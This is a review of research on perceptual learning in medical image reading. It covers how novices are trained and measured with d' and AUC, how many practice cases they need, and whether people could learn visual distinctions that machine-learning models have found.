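# Perceptual learning in radiology and other expert fields, and what it suggests about teaching people visual concepts found by machines

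## What is perceptual learning, and how is it measured?

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in picking out visual information, gained through practice. People who sort several hundred hip X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", with feedback after each one, usually come to spot fractures they missed at the start, often without being able to say what they now look for. Gold and Watanabe (2010), in *Perceptual learning*, reserve the term for permanent or semi-permanent changes, which excludes temporary effects such as the eyes' adjustment to a dark room.

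Machine learning has raised the new question of whether people can learn to see machine-found concepts. These are visual differences that people had never described but that a model came to depend on while learning to classify images from labelled examples. For example, a model might correctly sort photographs of the retina into two groups of patients when eye doctors see nothing that separates the groups. A teacher could not explain the difference, because no one can put it into words, but could show the doctors hundreds of photographs with the right answer attached. Researchers have trained people in this way on X-rays, tissue slides and skin photographs. Their results are the closest evidence available, although most of the distinctions they taught were ones that some expert could already see.

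Research on perceptual learning has two traditions. Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Perceptual Learning*, trace one to the German physiologist Alfred Volkmann, who measured in 1858 how practice sharpened people's ability to feel two touches on the skin as separate. The other goes back to 1897, when the American psychologists Bryan and Harter studied telegraph operators learning to follow messages in code. In the first tradition, laboratory researchers now train people on simple patterns, such as striped patches at slightly different tilts, and most of what is known about the mechanism comes from their work. In the second, researchers on expertise work with X-rays, faces or chess positions. Results from one tradition do not always apply to the other. In their review of the laboratory work, *Current directions in visual perceptual learning*, Lu and Dosher (2022) note that people often need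 far fewer trials to learn objects and scenes than to learn simple patterns.

### Learning to see and learning rules

Many writers on training still start from the work of the American psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who began studying perceptual learning in the 1950s. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) quotes her 1969 definition of it as "an increase in the ability to extract information from the environment" through experience and practice. On this view, the information is already in the image, but a novice looking straight at it does not use it. By classifying many examples, the learner discovers which differences between images are associated with the category and which to ignore.

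Most professional teaching relies on rules instead. The teacher names the signs of a disease and the student looks for them. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) write that radiology residents (doctors learning the specialty) are mostly taught this way, usually without large batches of similar cases or immediate feedback. Their example of what rules leave out is recognizing a face as male or female. People do this easily, using cues such as the distances between points on the face, the contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin, and the hair. Each cue is unreliable alone, and few people could list them.

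The psychologist Philip Kellman, who develops perceptual training software, argues that facts and procedures are of little use until a person can recognise which of them applies to the case at hand. In *Adaptive and Perceptual Learning Technologies in Medical Education and Training* (2013), he argues that this recognition is perceptual. He also rejects the idea that experts simply remember a great many examples. The next tumour will differ from every earlier one in place, size, orientation and contrast, and it will be in a patient whose anatomy the radiologist has never seen, so remembered images would rarely match it. In his view, practice improves both discovery, meaning that the learner finds the information that matters, and fluency, meaning that the learner picks it up faster and with less effort.

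The evidence for the claim about textbook knowledge is partly anecdotal. A radiologist who co-wrote the Waite review has met medical students who read about chest X-rays for a month and then could not interpret a new film. Experts don't rely on perceptual learning alone, though. Chen and colleagues suggest that conceptual teaching may explain some of the advantage that residents and radiologists have over briefly trained novices. For a concept found by a machine, there is little choice of method, because teaching a rule requires someone who can state it, while perceptual training needs only images and correct labels.

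### What changes in the brain

The main account of the mechanism is reweighting. Early areas of the visual cortex break an image down into simple features, such as edges at particular tilts in particular places. Later areas combine these signals into a decision. With practice, the later areas give more weight to the early signals that help and less to those that do not, while the early signals themselves stay much as they were. In its simplest form the evidence for "fracture" is a weighted sum:

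E = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the strength of one early signal, each w is its weight, and learning changes the w's.

An example with two signals shows why this helps. Suppose x₁ is on average one unit higher for broken hips than for intact ones, x₂ has the same average for both, and each varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of one unit. If a beginner weights them equally, their sum is on average one unit higher for broken hips and has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.71. If practice moves all the weight to x₁, the ratio rises to 1, a gain of about 40%, even though neither early signal has changed.

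Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2005) built a simulation on this principle. Its inputs imitate the tuned, noisy responses of early visual cortex, and a single decision unit computes their weighted sum. The weights change by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. When the experimenter gives feedback, the correct answer enters as an extra signal. According to *Visual Perceptual Learning and Models* (Dosher and Lu, 2017), the simulation matches people in that feedback matters a great deal when learners start near chance and much less when they start out fairly accurate.

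An older theory, which placed the change in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, has not held up well as a general account. Its main support was specificity: people who practised on a pattern in one part of the visual field often improved only there, or only at the practised tilt, and V1 neurons respond to small patches of the field and to particular tilts. But Lu and Dosher report that most experiments find some transfer to other places or patterns, which is hard to explain if all the learning happens in neurons that each cover one small patch. Reweighting would also produce specificity, because signals from different places reach the decision through separate connections, and practice on one set does not change the others. Dosher and Lu also cite recordings from monkeys in which changes in V1 and the neighbouring area V2 could explain perhaps only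 a tenth of the improvement in behaviour. When monkeys learned to judge the direction of moving dots, neurons changed in area LIP, which is involved in decisions, but not in MT, an earlier area that processes motion.

Early vision can change somewhat, however. In *Advances in perceptual learning*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite brain-imaging evidence of change in V1 and in the relay station that feeds it, and argue that the data still fit several theories. For *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4, a mid-level visual area, while two monkeys spent 15 days learning to find a line of bars hidden in clutter. Responses in the first 95 milliseconds, which mostly carry signals on their way up from the eye, did not change. Later responses, which feedback from higher areas influences, grew stronger, even in neurons tuned to a different tilt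 from the one practised. When the researchers turned the line by 90 degrees, the monkeys' accuracy fell almost to where it had started. Learning therefore affects visual cortex, apparently through feedback from higher areas, and the theory that only the final readout changes is too simple. But the earliest responses stayed stable, as that theory predicts, and this is the part of the theory that matters most for teaching.

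If that part is right, practice can improve the use of information that the early visual system already registers, including combinations of features that nobody had thought to combine. It should not help with a difference too fine or too faint for the eye to register, even if a computer can read it from the pixel values. How well the theory applies to medical images is uncertain, since most of the evidence for it comes from simple patterns. Chen and colleagues adopted it as a working assumption and compared the brain to a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of artificial neural network. Such networks generally learn faster from difficult examples, so the researchers expected the same of people. But novices who trained only on the harder X-rays did worse than those who trained on an ordinary mixture.

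### Measuring the skill

When a learner judges images as normal or abnormal, the hit rate is the share of abnormal images they call abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images they call abnormal. Neither rate means much without the other, because a person who calls every image abnormal has a hit rate of 100%.

The measure d' (d-prime) combines them:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

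The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula is based on a simple model in which each image produces some amount of evidence in the viewer's mind. The amounts form one bell curve for normal images and another, further to the right, for abnormal images. The viewer says "abnormal" whenever the evidence passes a personal cut-off. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d', which is the signal-to-noise ratio of the toy example above. A d' of 0 means that the viewer is at chance.

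A novice with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% has a d' of about 1.37. This is z(0.80) minus z(0.30), or 0.842 + 0.524.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", expresses the same skill as a probability: the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with 0.5 as chance. The curve in question plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off moves. When the two bell curves are equally wide, the difference between one draw from each has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so

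AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For the novice, 1.37/√2 is 0.97, and the AUC is about 0.83. A d' of 1 corresponds to 0.76 and a d' of 2 to 0.92. The conversion fails if abnormal images vary more than normal ones, as they may when some tumours are obvious and others barely visible. Researchers can then ask for confidence ratings and work out the AUC directly.

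Plain accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, is easier to grasp, but it depends not only on skill but also on how willing the person is to say "abnormal" and how common abnormal images are. Three invented readers illustrate this. Reader A is the novice above. Reader B is equally skilled but wants more evidence before calling an image abnormal. Reader C ignores the images and calls one in a hundred abnormal at random.

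| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d' | Accuracy if half the images are abnormal | Accuracy if 1 in 20 is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| B | 39% | 5% | 1.37 | 67.0% | 92.2% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0 | 50.0% | 94.1% |

When disease is rare, a reader who calls every film normal without looking can have the highest accuracy. Published error rates also differ with the mix of films. Waite and colleagues cite an error rate of about 33% for films that contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice, which includes normal films. If every error were a missed abnormality, a workload with one abnormal film in eight would account for the difference.

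A change in caution can also look like learning. Training that made novices reluctant to say "abnormal" would cut their false alarms without making them better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy on sets in which half the hips were fractured. They therefore repeated their analysis with d', which measures sensitivity separately from response bias, and got essentially the same results.

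### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures depend on the ground truth, which is the label that researchers treat as correct, and on the source of that label. Surgery is among the most reliable sources. In the hip study, surgeons had confirmed every fracture. The normal images showed the same patients' other hips. No surgeon would open a healthy hip to check, so these were presumably labelled normal because there was no sign of injury. For tumours, a common source is biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample.

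Often the only source of labels is expert opinion. The 33% error rate came from comparing radiologists with the consensus of a panel. A reader who noticed something real that the whole panel overlooked would be marked wrong. Expert consensus therefore cannot supply the labels for a concept found by a machine, because by definition the experts have not described it.

A patient's later outcome can serve as the label for an image. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which researchers sorted normal-looking mammograms by whether the woman was still free of cancer after two years or went on to develop it. Such labels don't require anyone to have seen anything in the image, but they take years to collect and contain some error, since a woman who is healthy at two years may fall ill in the third. A researcher could also use a model's own output as the label, but learners would then be practising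 agreement with the model, and its mistakes would count as right answers.

Bad labels distort the score and can also harm learning, because learners receive them as feedback. Lu and Dosher report that random or false feedback can eliminate learning, and that feedback that is consistently wrong in one direction can leave people with a lasting bias towards one answer.

### What a success shows, and what a failure shows

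If novices get better at classifying images they have not seen before, and the labels are sound, the distinction is teachable. The images contain the information, and at least some people can learn to see it through practice. Chen and colleagues estimated that their five best novices would match board-certified radiologists at this one task after 1,121 training images. They chose the five using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so that luck in the selection would not inflate the result. The estimate is a lower bound on what training can do, since a better method might achieve as much with fewer images or bring more people to the same level. Improvement does not show which feature the learners used. When taught a machine-found concept, they might reach the right answers through another cue that is correlated with it.

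A failure to learn shows only that this amount of practice, by this method, did not teach the distinction to these learners. The average novice in the hip study still fell short of the residents after 1,280 presentations, and the researchers could not say whether more training would have closed the gap. In laboratory studies, learning has sometimes failed because of the training rather than the learners' eyes. Lu and Dosher cite tasks that people could not learn until they received feedback after every trial, and Dosher and Lu add that learning can fail when a session mixes conflicting judgements.

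Excluding low scorers can also hide failures to learn. Chen and colleagues left out nine participants who scored at or below chance throughout, because they judged that these people had not engaged with the task. They may well be right, but someone who tried hard and could not see the fractures would have scored the same.

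## How are novices trained to read medical images?

Perceptual training consists of one short exercise, or trial, repeated hundreds of times. Johnston, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images*, used a typical version to teach university students to recognise an inflamed appendix. In each trial, the student saw a single slice from a CT scan, a cross-section of the body that a computer builds from many X-rays. The slice stayed on the screen until the student pressed a button for appendicitis or no appendicitis. A high beep followed a right answer and a low beep a wrong one. The slice then reappeared with the correct diagnosis in words and a green arrow pointing to the appendix. A session of 160 trials took 20 to 25 minutes, an average of less than ten seconds per trial.

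Hospital residents see whichever patients come in during their shifts, whereas the appendicitis program showed trainees about 400 cases an hour. But the program left out much of a radiologist's job, which includes finding the slice that matters, considering the patient's symptoms and blood tests, and watching for other diseases. In the study, an expert had already picked the slice that best showed each appendix.

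Programs differ in what learners see after they answer. With right/wrong feedback, they learn only whether they were correct, or what the true label was. With location feedback, they also see where in the image the telling feature lies. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, novices practised on tissue slides, and the computer highlighted any diseased area after each answer.

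### Choosing the next image

Kellman's adaptive learning modules (PALMs) use the learner's record so far to choose the next image, rather than shuffling the images. Kellman and Krasne (2018) describe how they work in *Accelerating expertise*. A module teaches many categories at once, such as a dozen kinds of skin lesion, and keeps a priority score for each. Before every trial, the program picks the category with the highest score and shows an image from it, usually one that the learner has not seen. Kellman calls the scoring system Adaptive Response Time-based Sequencing (ARTS).

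Adaptive spacing is based on the idea that people learn most from seeing a category again when they can still identify it, but only with some effort. The ideal gap between encounters grows as the learner improves and varies from person to person, so no fixed timetable suits everyone. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the right gap, because someone who takes ten seconds to name a lesion correctly is probably still reasoning from its features, whereas someone who takes two seconds probably recognises it.

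Kellman gives the rules in words. A wrong answer gives a category a high score, so that it returns soon. A slow correct answer gives a lower score, and a quick correct answer a lower one still. No category can appear twice in a row, because the learner would only be repeating an answer still in mind. Categories that have not yet appeared wait with a fixed starting score. He notes that many equations would follow these rules. The one below has the form that Mettler, Massey and Kellman gave to ARTS in 2011:

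P = a(N − D) × (b(1 − α) ln(RT/r) + αW)

P is the priority of a category, and N is the number of trials since it last appeared, so N is 1 for the category just shown. D is the enforced delay, in trials. The symbol α is 1 if the learner's last answer in that category was wrong and 0 if it was right. RT is the learner's response time, r is a reference time in the same units, and ln is the natural logarithm. W is the weight given to an error, and the constants a and b set the scale. The term with W counts only after a mistake, and the term with RT counts only after a correct answer. Both terms grow with every trial that passes.

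Suppose that a, b and D are all 1, that r is one second, that W is 10, and that a category not yet shown has a score of 5 (invented values that keep the sums short). On trial 1 the learner fails to recognise a bulla, which is a large blister. On trial 2 the learner correctly identifies a nodule, a solid lump, but takes nine seconds. On trial 3 the learner identifies a macule, a flat spot, in three seconds. The scores before trial 4 are:

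- bulla: (3 − 1) × 10 = 20
- nodule: (2 − 1) × ln 9 = 2.2
- macule: (1 − 1) × ln 3 = 0

The program therefore shows another bulla, and this time the learner gets it right in six seconds. Before trial 5 the bulla's score is 0, the nodule's is 4.4 and the macule's is 1.1. All are below 5, so the program introduces a new category. Before trial 6 the nodule's score has reached 6.6, so the program shows it again. The macule, which the learner recognised most quickly, cannot score higher than the unseen categories until trial 9.

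A category is retired from practice once the learner has correctly identified three of its images in a row, each within a target time. The remaining trials go to the categories not yet retired. Kellman and Krasne set the target at 15 seconds for heart tracings. Rimoin, Altieri and colleagues (2015), in *Training pattern recognition of skin lesion morphology, configuration, and distribution*, set it at six seconds for skin lesions. A student who made no mistakes could retire the 12 types of lesion in 36 trials, but first-year medical students needed 121 on average. Some categories will be retired by luck, because each trial offered four possible answers and a student who guessed quickly would get any given three in a row right about once in 64 attempts.

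### What the modules achieved

UCLA medical students took modules on skin tissue under the microscope and on skin lesions as they appear on patients. Medical students and emergency medicine residents took a module on electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Before and after training, everyone took a test that gave no feedback and used images not included in the training.

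| Module | Learners | Correct before | Correct after | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tissue | 161 first-year students | 54% | 66% | usually 15–35 min |
| Skin tissue | 162 second-year students | 51% | 64% | usually 15–35 min |
| Type of skin lesion | 79 first-year volunteers | 66% | 84% | 17 min |
| Arrangement of lesions | 155 second-year students | 70% | 86% | 11 min |
| Spread of lesions over the body | 155 second-year students | 85% | 94% | 7 min |
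| Electrocardiograms | third-year students | 54% | 86% | 1.5 hours |
| Electrocardiograms | emergency medicine residents | 76% | 90% | 40 min |

People also got faster. First-year students took an average of 15.8 seconds over a tissue slide before training and 6.2 seconds afterwards.

These gains are large for so little practice, but none of the comparisons includes a group that took both tests without training in between, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to the test. This is unlikely to explain much of a 32-point rise on electrocardiograms, but it leaves more doubt about the smaller gains. Rimoin and colleagues rotated three versions of their tests among the students, so an easier second version cannot explain the rise in their study. Kellman also had a stake in the results because he was president of Insight Learning Technology, a company with patents on the method.

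*Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (Krasne, Hillman and colleagues, 2013) describes a tissue module that taught students to tell injury and repair, inflammation, tumour growth and normal skin apart, at high and low magnification. Students typically met the module's criteria within 35 minutes, but then misjudged about a third of the new images in the final test. A short run of correct answers is weak evidence of skill when the images within a category vary a lot.

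The dermatology study had a comparison group for its delayed test, but students were not randomly assigned to it. The module on types of lesion was optional in the first year, and about half the class took it. A year later, with no further teaching on the subject, the whole class took a new test before training. Students who had taken the module scored 78.7%, and their classmates scored 69.7%. The volunteers had gained 17.8 points the year before, so their nine-point lead was about half the original gain. Volunteers may be keener or more able, but the two groups did not differ significantly the first time each took the test, or on the other two modules. After the second-year training, the gap narrowed to 1.9 points, with scores of 87.3% and 85.4%.

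Kellman and Krasne report a similar lead for electrocardiograms. The 113 people who had taken the module a year earlier scored 67%, against 58% for 143 who had not. Third-year students had scored 86% straight after training, so most of the trained group's gain had probably gone. Speed held up better, with 50% of the trained group's answers both correct and given within 15 seconds, against 33% for the others. Kellman and Krasne do not explain how people came to be in each group. For the tissue module, Krasne and colleagues found that scores on a delayed test were still well above the starting level. According to Insight Learning Technology's web page *Histopathology PALM Training*, the delay was six to seven weeks.

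None of these medical studies had a group that saw the same images in random order, so it is unknown how much of this success is due to the adaptive scoring. Kellman and Krasne cite a 2014 experiment by Mettler and Kellman in which ARTS beat random order at teaching visual categories, but showing the same tissue slides in random order might have worked nearly as well. The feedback may also have mattered. After each electrocardiogram, learners saw a written description of the diagnosis and marks on the tracing where its signs appeared, so they were learning rules as well as practising recognition.

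### Showing learners where to look

Johnston and colleagues tried to separate the effect of location feedback from that of right/wrong feedback. They first checked that a single CT slice contains enough information for the diagnosis. Twelve radiologists looked at 200 slices, half of them showing appendicitis, and got more than 90% right, with an average d' of 2.91. (By the formula in the previous section, that is an AUC of about 0.98.)

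The students, who had no medical training, watched a ten-minute slideshow about the normal and the inflamed appendix, then practised on the same 160 slices on each of five days. The analysis covers 49 of the 62 who enrolled. The rest dropped out or ignored the instructions, for example by pressing the same button over and over. The average d' was 0.97 by the end of training and 1.18 on 40 new slices, which is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.80. About two hours of practice therefore gave them real skill, though much less than the radiologists had. They tended to find the same slices difficult as the radiologists did, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

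The researchers then recruited 15 more students and removed the green arrow, leaving everything else the same. They dropped one student because of technical errors, and the other 14 reached a d' of only 0.33 on the practice slices. On new slices they scored 0.52, which was not reliably better than chance. The researchers think right/wrong feedback helps only people who are looking in roughly the right place. The appendix is small, its position varies, and most of the slice has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The thigh bone in a hip X-ray is much easier to find, which may be why the novices in the hip-fracture study learned from right/wrong feedback alone.

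The result matters for machine-found concepts because a trainer can give only right/wrong feedback if the model cannot show where in the image it finds a difference. But the evidence is weaker than the contrast between 0.97 and 0.33 suggests. The two groups signed up for separate studies, and students were not randomly assigned to a type of feedback. The difference on the practice slices was statistically significant, but the paper reports no direct comparison on new slices, which are the better test of learning. The gap there, calculated from the paper's averages, is 0.66 with a standard error of about 0.41, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

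The study also did not test students before training. Its analysis assumes that every student began at a d' of 0, although they had all just watched the slideshow, so it cannot separate what the slideshow taught from what the practice taught. The students who trained without the arrow watched the same slideshow and still ended near chance, which suggests that the slideshow taught little by itself.

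### Starting with easy cases

Many teachers would start a beginner on clear cases and leave the subtle ones until later. To test this approach, Johnston and colleagues ranked the slices by how often the earlier students had got them right. They gave 14 new students the easier half for two days, a mixture on the third day and the harder half for the last two.

The easy-first order made no detectable difference. On easy slices the new group reached a d' of 1.63, against 1.72 for the students who had seen everything in random order. On hard slices the figures were 0.41 and 0.57, and on new slices 0.95 and 1.18. Again, students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Only 12 students were left in the analysis, and the standard error on the new slices was 0.64, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. The paper also counts a lower "learning rate" against the easy-first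 order, but by its own definition a lower rate means faster change.

The researchers suggest why the usual advice might fail. In a laboratory task with tilted stripes, easy and hard trials depend on the same rule, and the angles are closer together in the hard ones. Easy and hard cases of appendicitis may differ in kind, so that practice on the obvious ones teaches little about the others. The researchers also note that their sorting was crude and not tailored to the individual learner. The adaptive modules adjust to the individual, but they rank whole categories rather than single images, so this experiment provides little evidence about them.

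### Simulated cases

Good practice cases are slow to collect, because someone has to find them and establish the right answer for each. *Towards AI-augmented radiology education* (Borgbjerg, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes a web program that generates them instead. It teaches people to spot lung nodules, small round growths that are sometimes early cancers, on chest X-rays. A neural network first outlines the lungs to show where a nodule could be. The program then generates a roughly spherical shape, makes its edge irregular, blurs it, matches it to the brightness and graininess of the surrounding lung, and blends it into the picture at a random spot. The user can set the number, size, faintness and sharpness of the nodules. After the learner marks the suspicious places, the program colours correct marks green and incorrect ones red, and can highlight missed nodules.

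Because the program places the nodules itself, their exact locations are known, and it can produce as many cases as needed. Three radiologists who rated a mixture of real and simulated nodules could not reliably tell them apart, though with so few readers the test could have missed small differences. Borgbjerg and colleagues did not test whether practising with the program makes people better at reading X-rays. They rely on a 2015 study by Auffermann and colleagues, in which trainees from outside radiology became better at identifying nodules after practising with simulated ones inserted by hand.

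The method also depends on knowing what the abnormality looks like. The programmers could write a recipe for nodules because radiologists have long described them, but nobody could write one for a visual difference that only a model has detected.

### Learning from an AI's predictions

A model's output can serve as teaching material. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, all of them new to reading scans. The trainees judged whether a nodule on a lung CT scan was cancerous. Both experiments assigned trainees to groups at random, unlike the studies of the adaptive modules and of appendicitis.

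The trainees all heard an hour's lecture and then watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten cases. Some saw the cases with an AI system's output: a green outline round the nodule, an estimated probability of cancer and seven measurements such as volume and density. The others watched the same instructor cover the same cases without it. Everyone then judged 30 new scans. Surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up without significant change had confirmed the benign nodules. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

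Among trainees who judged the scans without help, those who had trained with the AI got 71.0% right and the others 67.8%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and part of it reflects greater caution about calling a nodule cancerous. On average, the AI-trained group caught slightly fewer cancers (75% against 79%) and raised fewer false alarms (33% against 43%). These averages give a d' of about 1.11 against 0.97, so the AI-trained group was also a little better at telling cancerous nodules from benign ones.

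The second experiment produced a larger effect. One group of 80 trained without the AI, then saw its output beside the scan for the first 15 cases but not for the last 15. On those last 15 they got 87.7% right, against 77.8% for a group that had never had the AI. A third group saw the AI's outline of the nodule and its probability of cancer during the workshop, but not its measurements, and later scored 82.4% unaided. This group is the most interesting for machine-found concepts, because its members learned something without any explanation from the AI. However, nodules are already familiar to doctors, and the trainees had just heard a lecture about them.

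It is not clear why the AI helped more during practice than in the workshop. He, Li and colleagues suggest that trainees who were judging a case themselves could compare their reading with the AI's and look again at what they had missed. The trainees did not simply copy the AI. In those first 15 cases, they disagreed with its classification 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right. A cash prize for the top 3% gave them a reason to make an effort, and less motivated learners might have relied on the AI more.

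Learning from a single model may also leave people with the same blind spots. The researchers combined the trainees' answers into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority vote. If the members had made their mistakes independently, committees from the group that trained with the AI in the first experiment would have been right 79.7% of the time. They were actually right 73.3% of the time, because members tended to go wrong on the same scans. The shortfall was 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 points for trainees who never had the AI. In the second experiment, it was only 2.6 points for the group that had used the AI during practice. The trainees read all the unaided scans soon after training, so neither experiment can show how much of the skill would remain after a few months.

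## How many cases does it take to learn a visual category?

Novices who practise one medical distinction for between 600 and 2,000 trials usually end up clearly above chance. How close they come to specialists is less clear, because only one of the four studies that count practice most carefully gave specialists the same test.

To measure how much practice people need to learn a visual category, some researchers give everyone the same number of trials and then test how much each person has learned. Others let people practise until they reach a set score and count the trials it took.

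### The same number of trials for everyone

Chen and colleagues varied the dose across six experiments on hip fractures, with 22 to 25 students in each.

| Experiment | Different images | Times each image appeared | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 62, all difficult | 4 | 248 |
| 3 | 320 | 1 | 320 |
| 4 | 320 | 2 | 640 |
| 5 | 640 | 1 | 640 |
| 6 | 640 | 2, on consecutive days | 1,280 |

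On each trial, the student saw one hip and decided whether it was broken. After a mistake, the program showed the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture. The students' success is therefore not evidence that right/wrong feedback alone would have been enough.

Students in the first two experiments took a short test before training and got 55.9% right, slightly better than guessing (a d' of about 0.3 for someone with no bias towards either answer). After training, all six groups judged new images without feedback. Accuracy rose with the number of trials, except in the group that had practised on difficult images. No group's average reached that of five residents in their first two years or five board-certified radiologists with an average of 8.5 years' experience.

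The strongest students did much better. Chen and colleagues argue that because radiologists were selected on merit, a realistic comparison should select students too. They picked the best five students in each experiment using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half. These students caught up with the residents after about 1,037 trials and with the radiologists after about 1,121.

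Chen and colleagues estimated the figure of 1,121 trials by drawing a straight line between their results at 640 and 1,280 trials. Skill usually grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so the true number may be somewhat lower. The 1,121 trials would include at most 640 different images, because the students who completed 1,280 trials saw every image twice. The researchers calculated their estimate of 52 minutes by multiplying the number of trials by the 2.77 seconds a student took to read an image, which leaves out any time spent studying the corrections.

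The match with radiologists is also less certain than it sounds. The comparison involved five students and five doctors, and each student's score rests on 40 images. The students had just practised on hundreds of images like those in the test, cropped around the hip and half of them showing fractures, while the radiologists had no practice with the format. Chen and colleagues also noticed that novices kept learning during the test, even without feedback, which would raise their scores in the second half.

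Finding lung tumours on chest X-rays is harder than spotting hip fractures, which are fairly easy to see. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) taught 60 novices to find the tumours over four days, with 180 trials a day (720 each). Each trial showed two X-rays side by side, only one of which had a tumour. The novices clicked on the X-ray they thought had the tumour and saw which was correct, then clicked on where they thought the tumour was and saw its true position.

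In the tests, novices judged one X-ray at a time without feedback. Before training, their average d' was indistinguishable from 0. The third experiment gives the cleanest result because its 24 participants never saw a new test image more than once. After 720 trials with location feedback, their d' on new images had risen modestly, from 0.08 to 0.74. A d' of 0.74 is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.70. The other three groups finished between 0.66 and 1.01, but they had seen some of the "new" images in earlier tests.

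How much novices learned depended on how visible the tumours were. The X-rays came from a database with a rating for each tumour, from 1 (most subtle) to 5 (most obvious). After training, novices said "cancer" to 66% of new X-rays with the most obvious tumours and 41% of those with the subtlest. They also said "cancer" to 41% of normal X-rays, so they did no better than guessing on the subtlest tumours. Only six of the 80 tumours in the study had the lowest rating, so someone who trained on 30 pairs of X-rays would have practised on about two of them, which is too few to tell whether people can learn to see such tumours.

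Sha and colleagues also showed the novices parts of images to test what they were using. In the third experiment, novices who saw only a square cut tightly around the tumour reached a d' of just 0.08 on new images. With the tumour removed and the rest of the X-ray left, they reached 0.14 on new images but 0.44 on images they had practised, so they had evidently memorised incidental details, such as an unusually dark rib cage. A square twice as wide as the tumour worked better, and the 12 people who tried it improved on both old and new images. The researchers conclude that the main signal is the contrast between the tumour and the tissue just around it. This is plausible, but they lacked precise measurements of the tumours, so the tight square may have included some surrounding tissue.

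### Practising to a set standard

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, trained people to tell mammograms with cancer from mammograms with a suspicious but benign finding. Hegdé calls this "deep learning" by analogy, because the participants, like a neural network, learned from labelled examples without anyone telling them what to look for. They heard a sound only after correct answers. They trained in blocks of 48 trials until they reached a d' of at least 1.35 in three blocks in a row on the same day.

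The 14 people in Hegdé's main experiment needed between 12 and 39 blocks (576 to 1,872 trials), with an average of 24.7 blocks (about 1,190 trials). A later paper, *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, puts the number needed at about 600 cases, but only Hegdé's fastest learner needed that few.

All 14 reached the standard, but this is weak evidence of how many people can, because three others left the experiment partway through. They were below the standard when they stopped, as was a fourth person who left one of the smaller follow-up experiments. The average of 1,190 trials therefore describes only those who succeeded, and would be higher for everyone who started. Scores based on 48 trials are also noisy. At this level of skill, d' varies by about 0.4 from block to block by chance alone, so a person slightly below the standard could eventually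 pass by luck. The final test, which used mammograms that Hegdé had kept out of the training, is more reliable evidence, and all 14 had improved on it.

Hegdé deliberately chose easy cancers, either specks of calcium or distinct masses. Beginners tended to report anything conspicuous, such as a patch of dense tissue. The one learner whose progress he describes in detail improved at first mainly by raising fewer false alarms, and their hit rate rose later.

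Xu, Rourke and colleagues (2016), in *Training Melanoma Detection in Photographs Using the Perceptual Expertise Training Approach*, also required students to reach a set accuracy, but on the practice images themselves. They taught 13 students to tell melanomas from harmless pigmented spots, using 80 photographs, ten for each of four types of melanoma and four types of harmless spot. The students learned one type of each per day for four days. The program added two photographs at a time, and students had to sort everything in the current set with 95% accuracy before it added more. Each day ended with a test on all the photographs so far, which also required 95% accuracy. A student who made no mistakes would have needed 640 trials, so the real number must have been higher. Xu and colleagues put the sessions at 20 to 25 minutes each.

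The students' average d' on new photographs was 1.71 after training and 1.57 a week later. Their hit and false-alarm rates before training imply a d' of about 0.9. Most of the gain came from a fall in the false-alarm rate from 42% to 23%, while the hit rate hardly changed.

Unlike the other three studies, this one had a control group. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 14 other students to take the tests without the training. These students did not improve, so familiarity with the test does not explain the result. Everyone had spent five minutes reading the ABCDE rules (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolution) that doctors teach for spotting melanoma. After reading only these rules, both groups called more than 40% of harmless spots melanoma, perhaps partly because the signs are hard to judge. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which three observers agreed on whether a border was irregular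 only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The main weakness is the choice of photographs. Three dermatologists had checked that each was a classic example of its type, so the students learned to recognise typical melanomas, but doctors also have to recognise atypical ones.

### The doses side by side

| | Hip fracture | Lung tumour | Breast cancer | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ground truth | Surgery; the patient's other hip served as normal | Labels in a public database | Labels in a public database, checked by radiologists | Three dermatologists |
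| Different training images | 62 to 640 | 60 or 120 | Up to 1,216 | 80 |
| Trials | 200 to 1,280 | 720 | 576 to 1,872 | At least 640 |
| Time | About 52 minutes of reading for 1,121 trials | Four daily sessions | At the learner's own pace | Four sessions of 20 to 25 minutes |
| Start | 55.9% correct | d' about 0 | Near chance in the examples given | d' about 0.9 |
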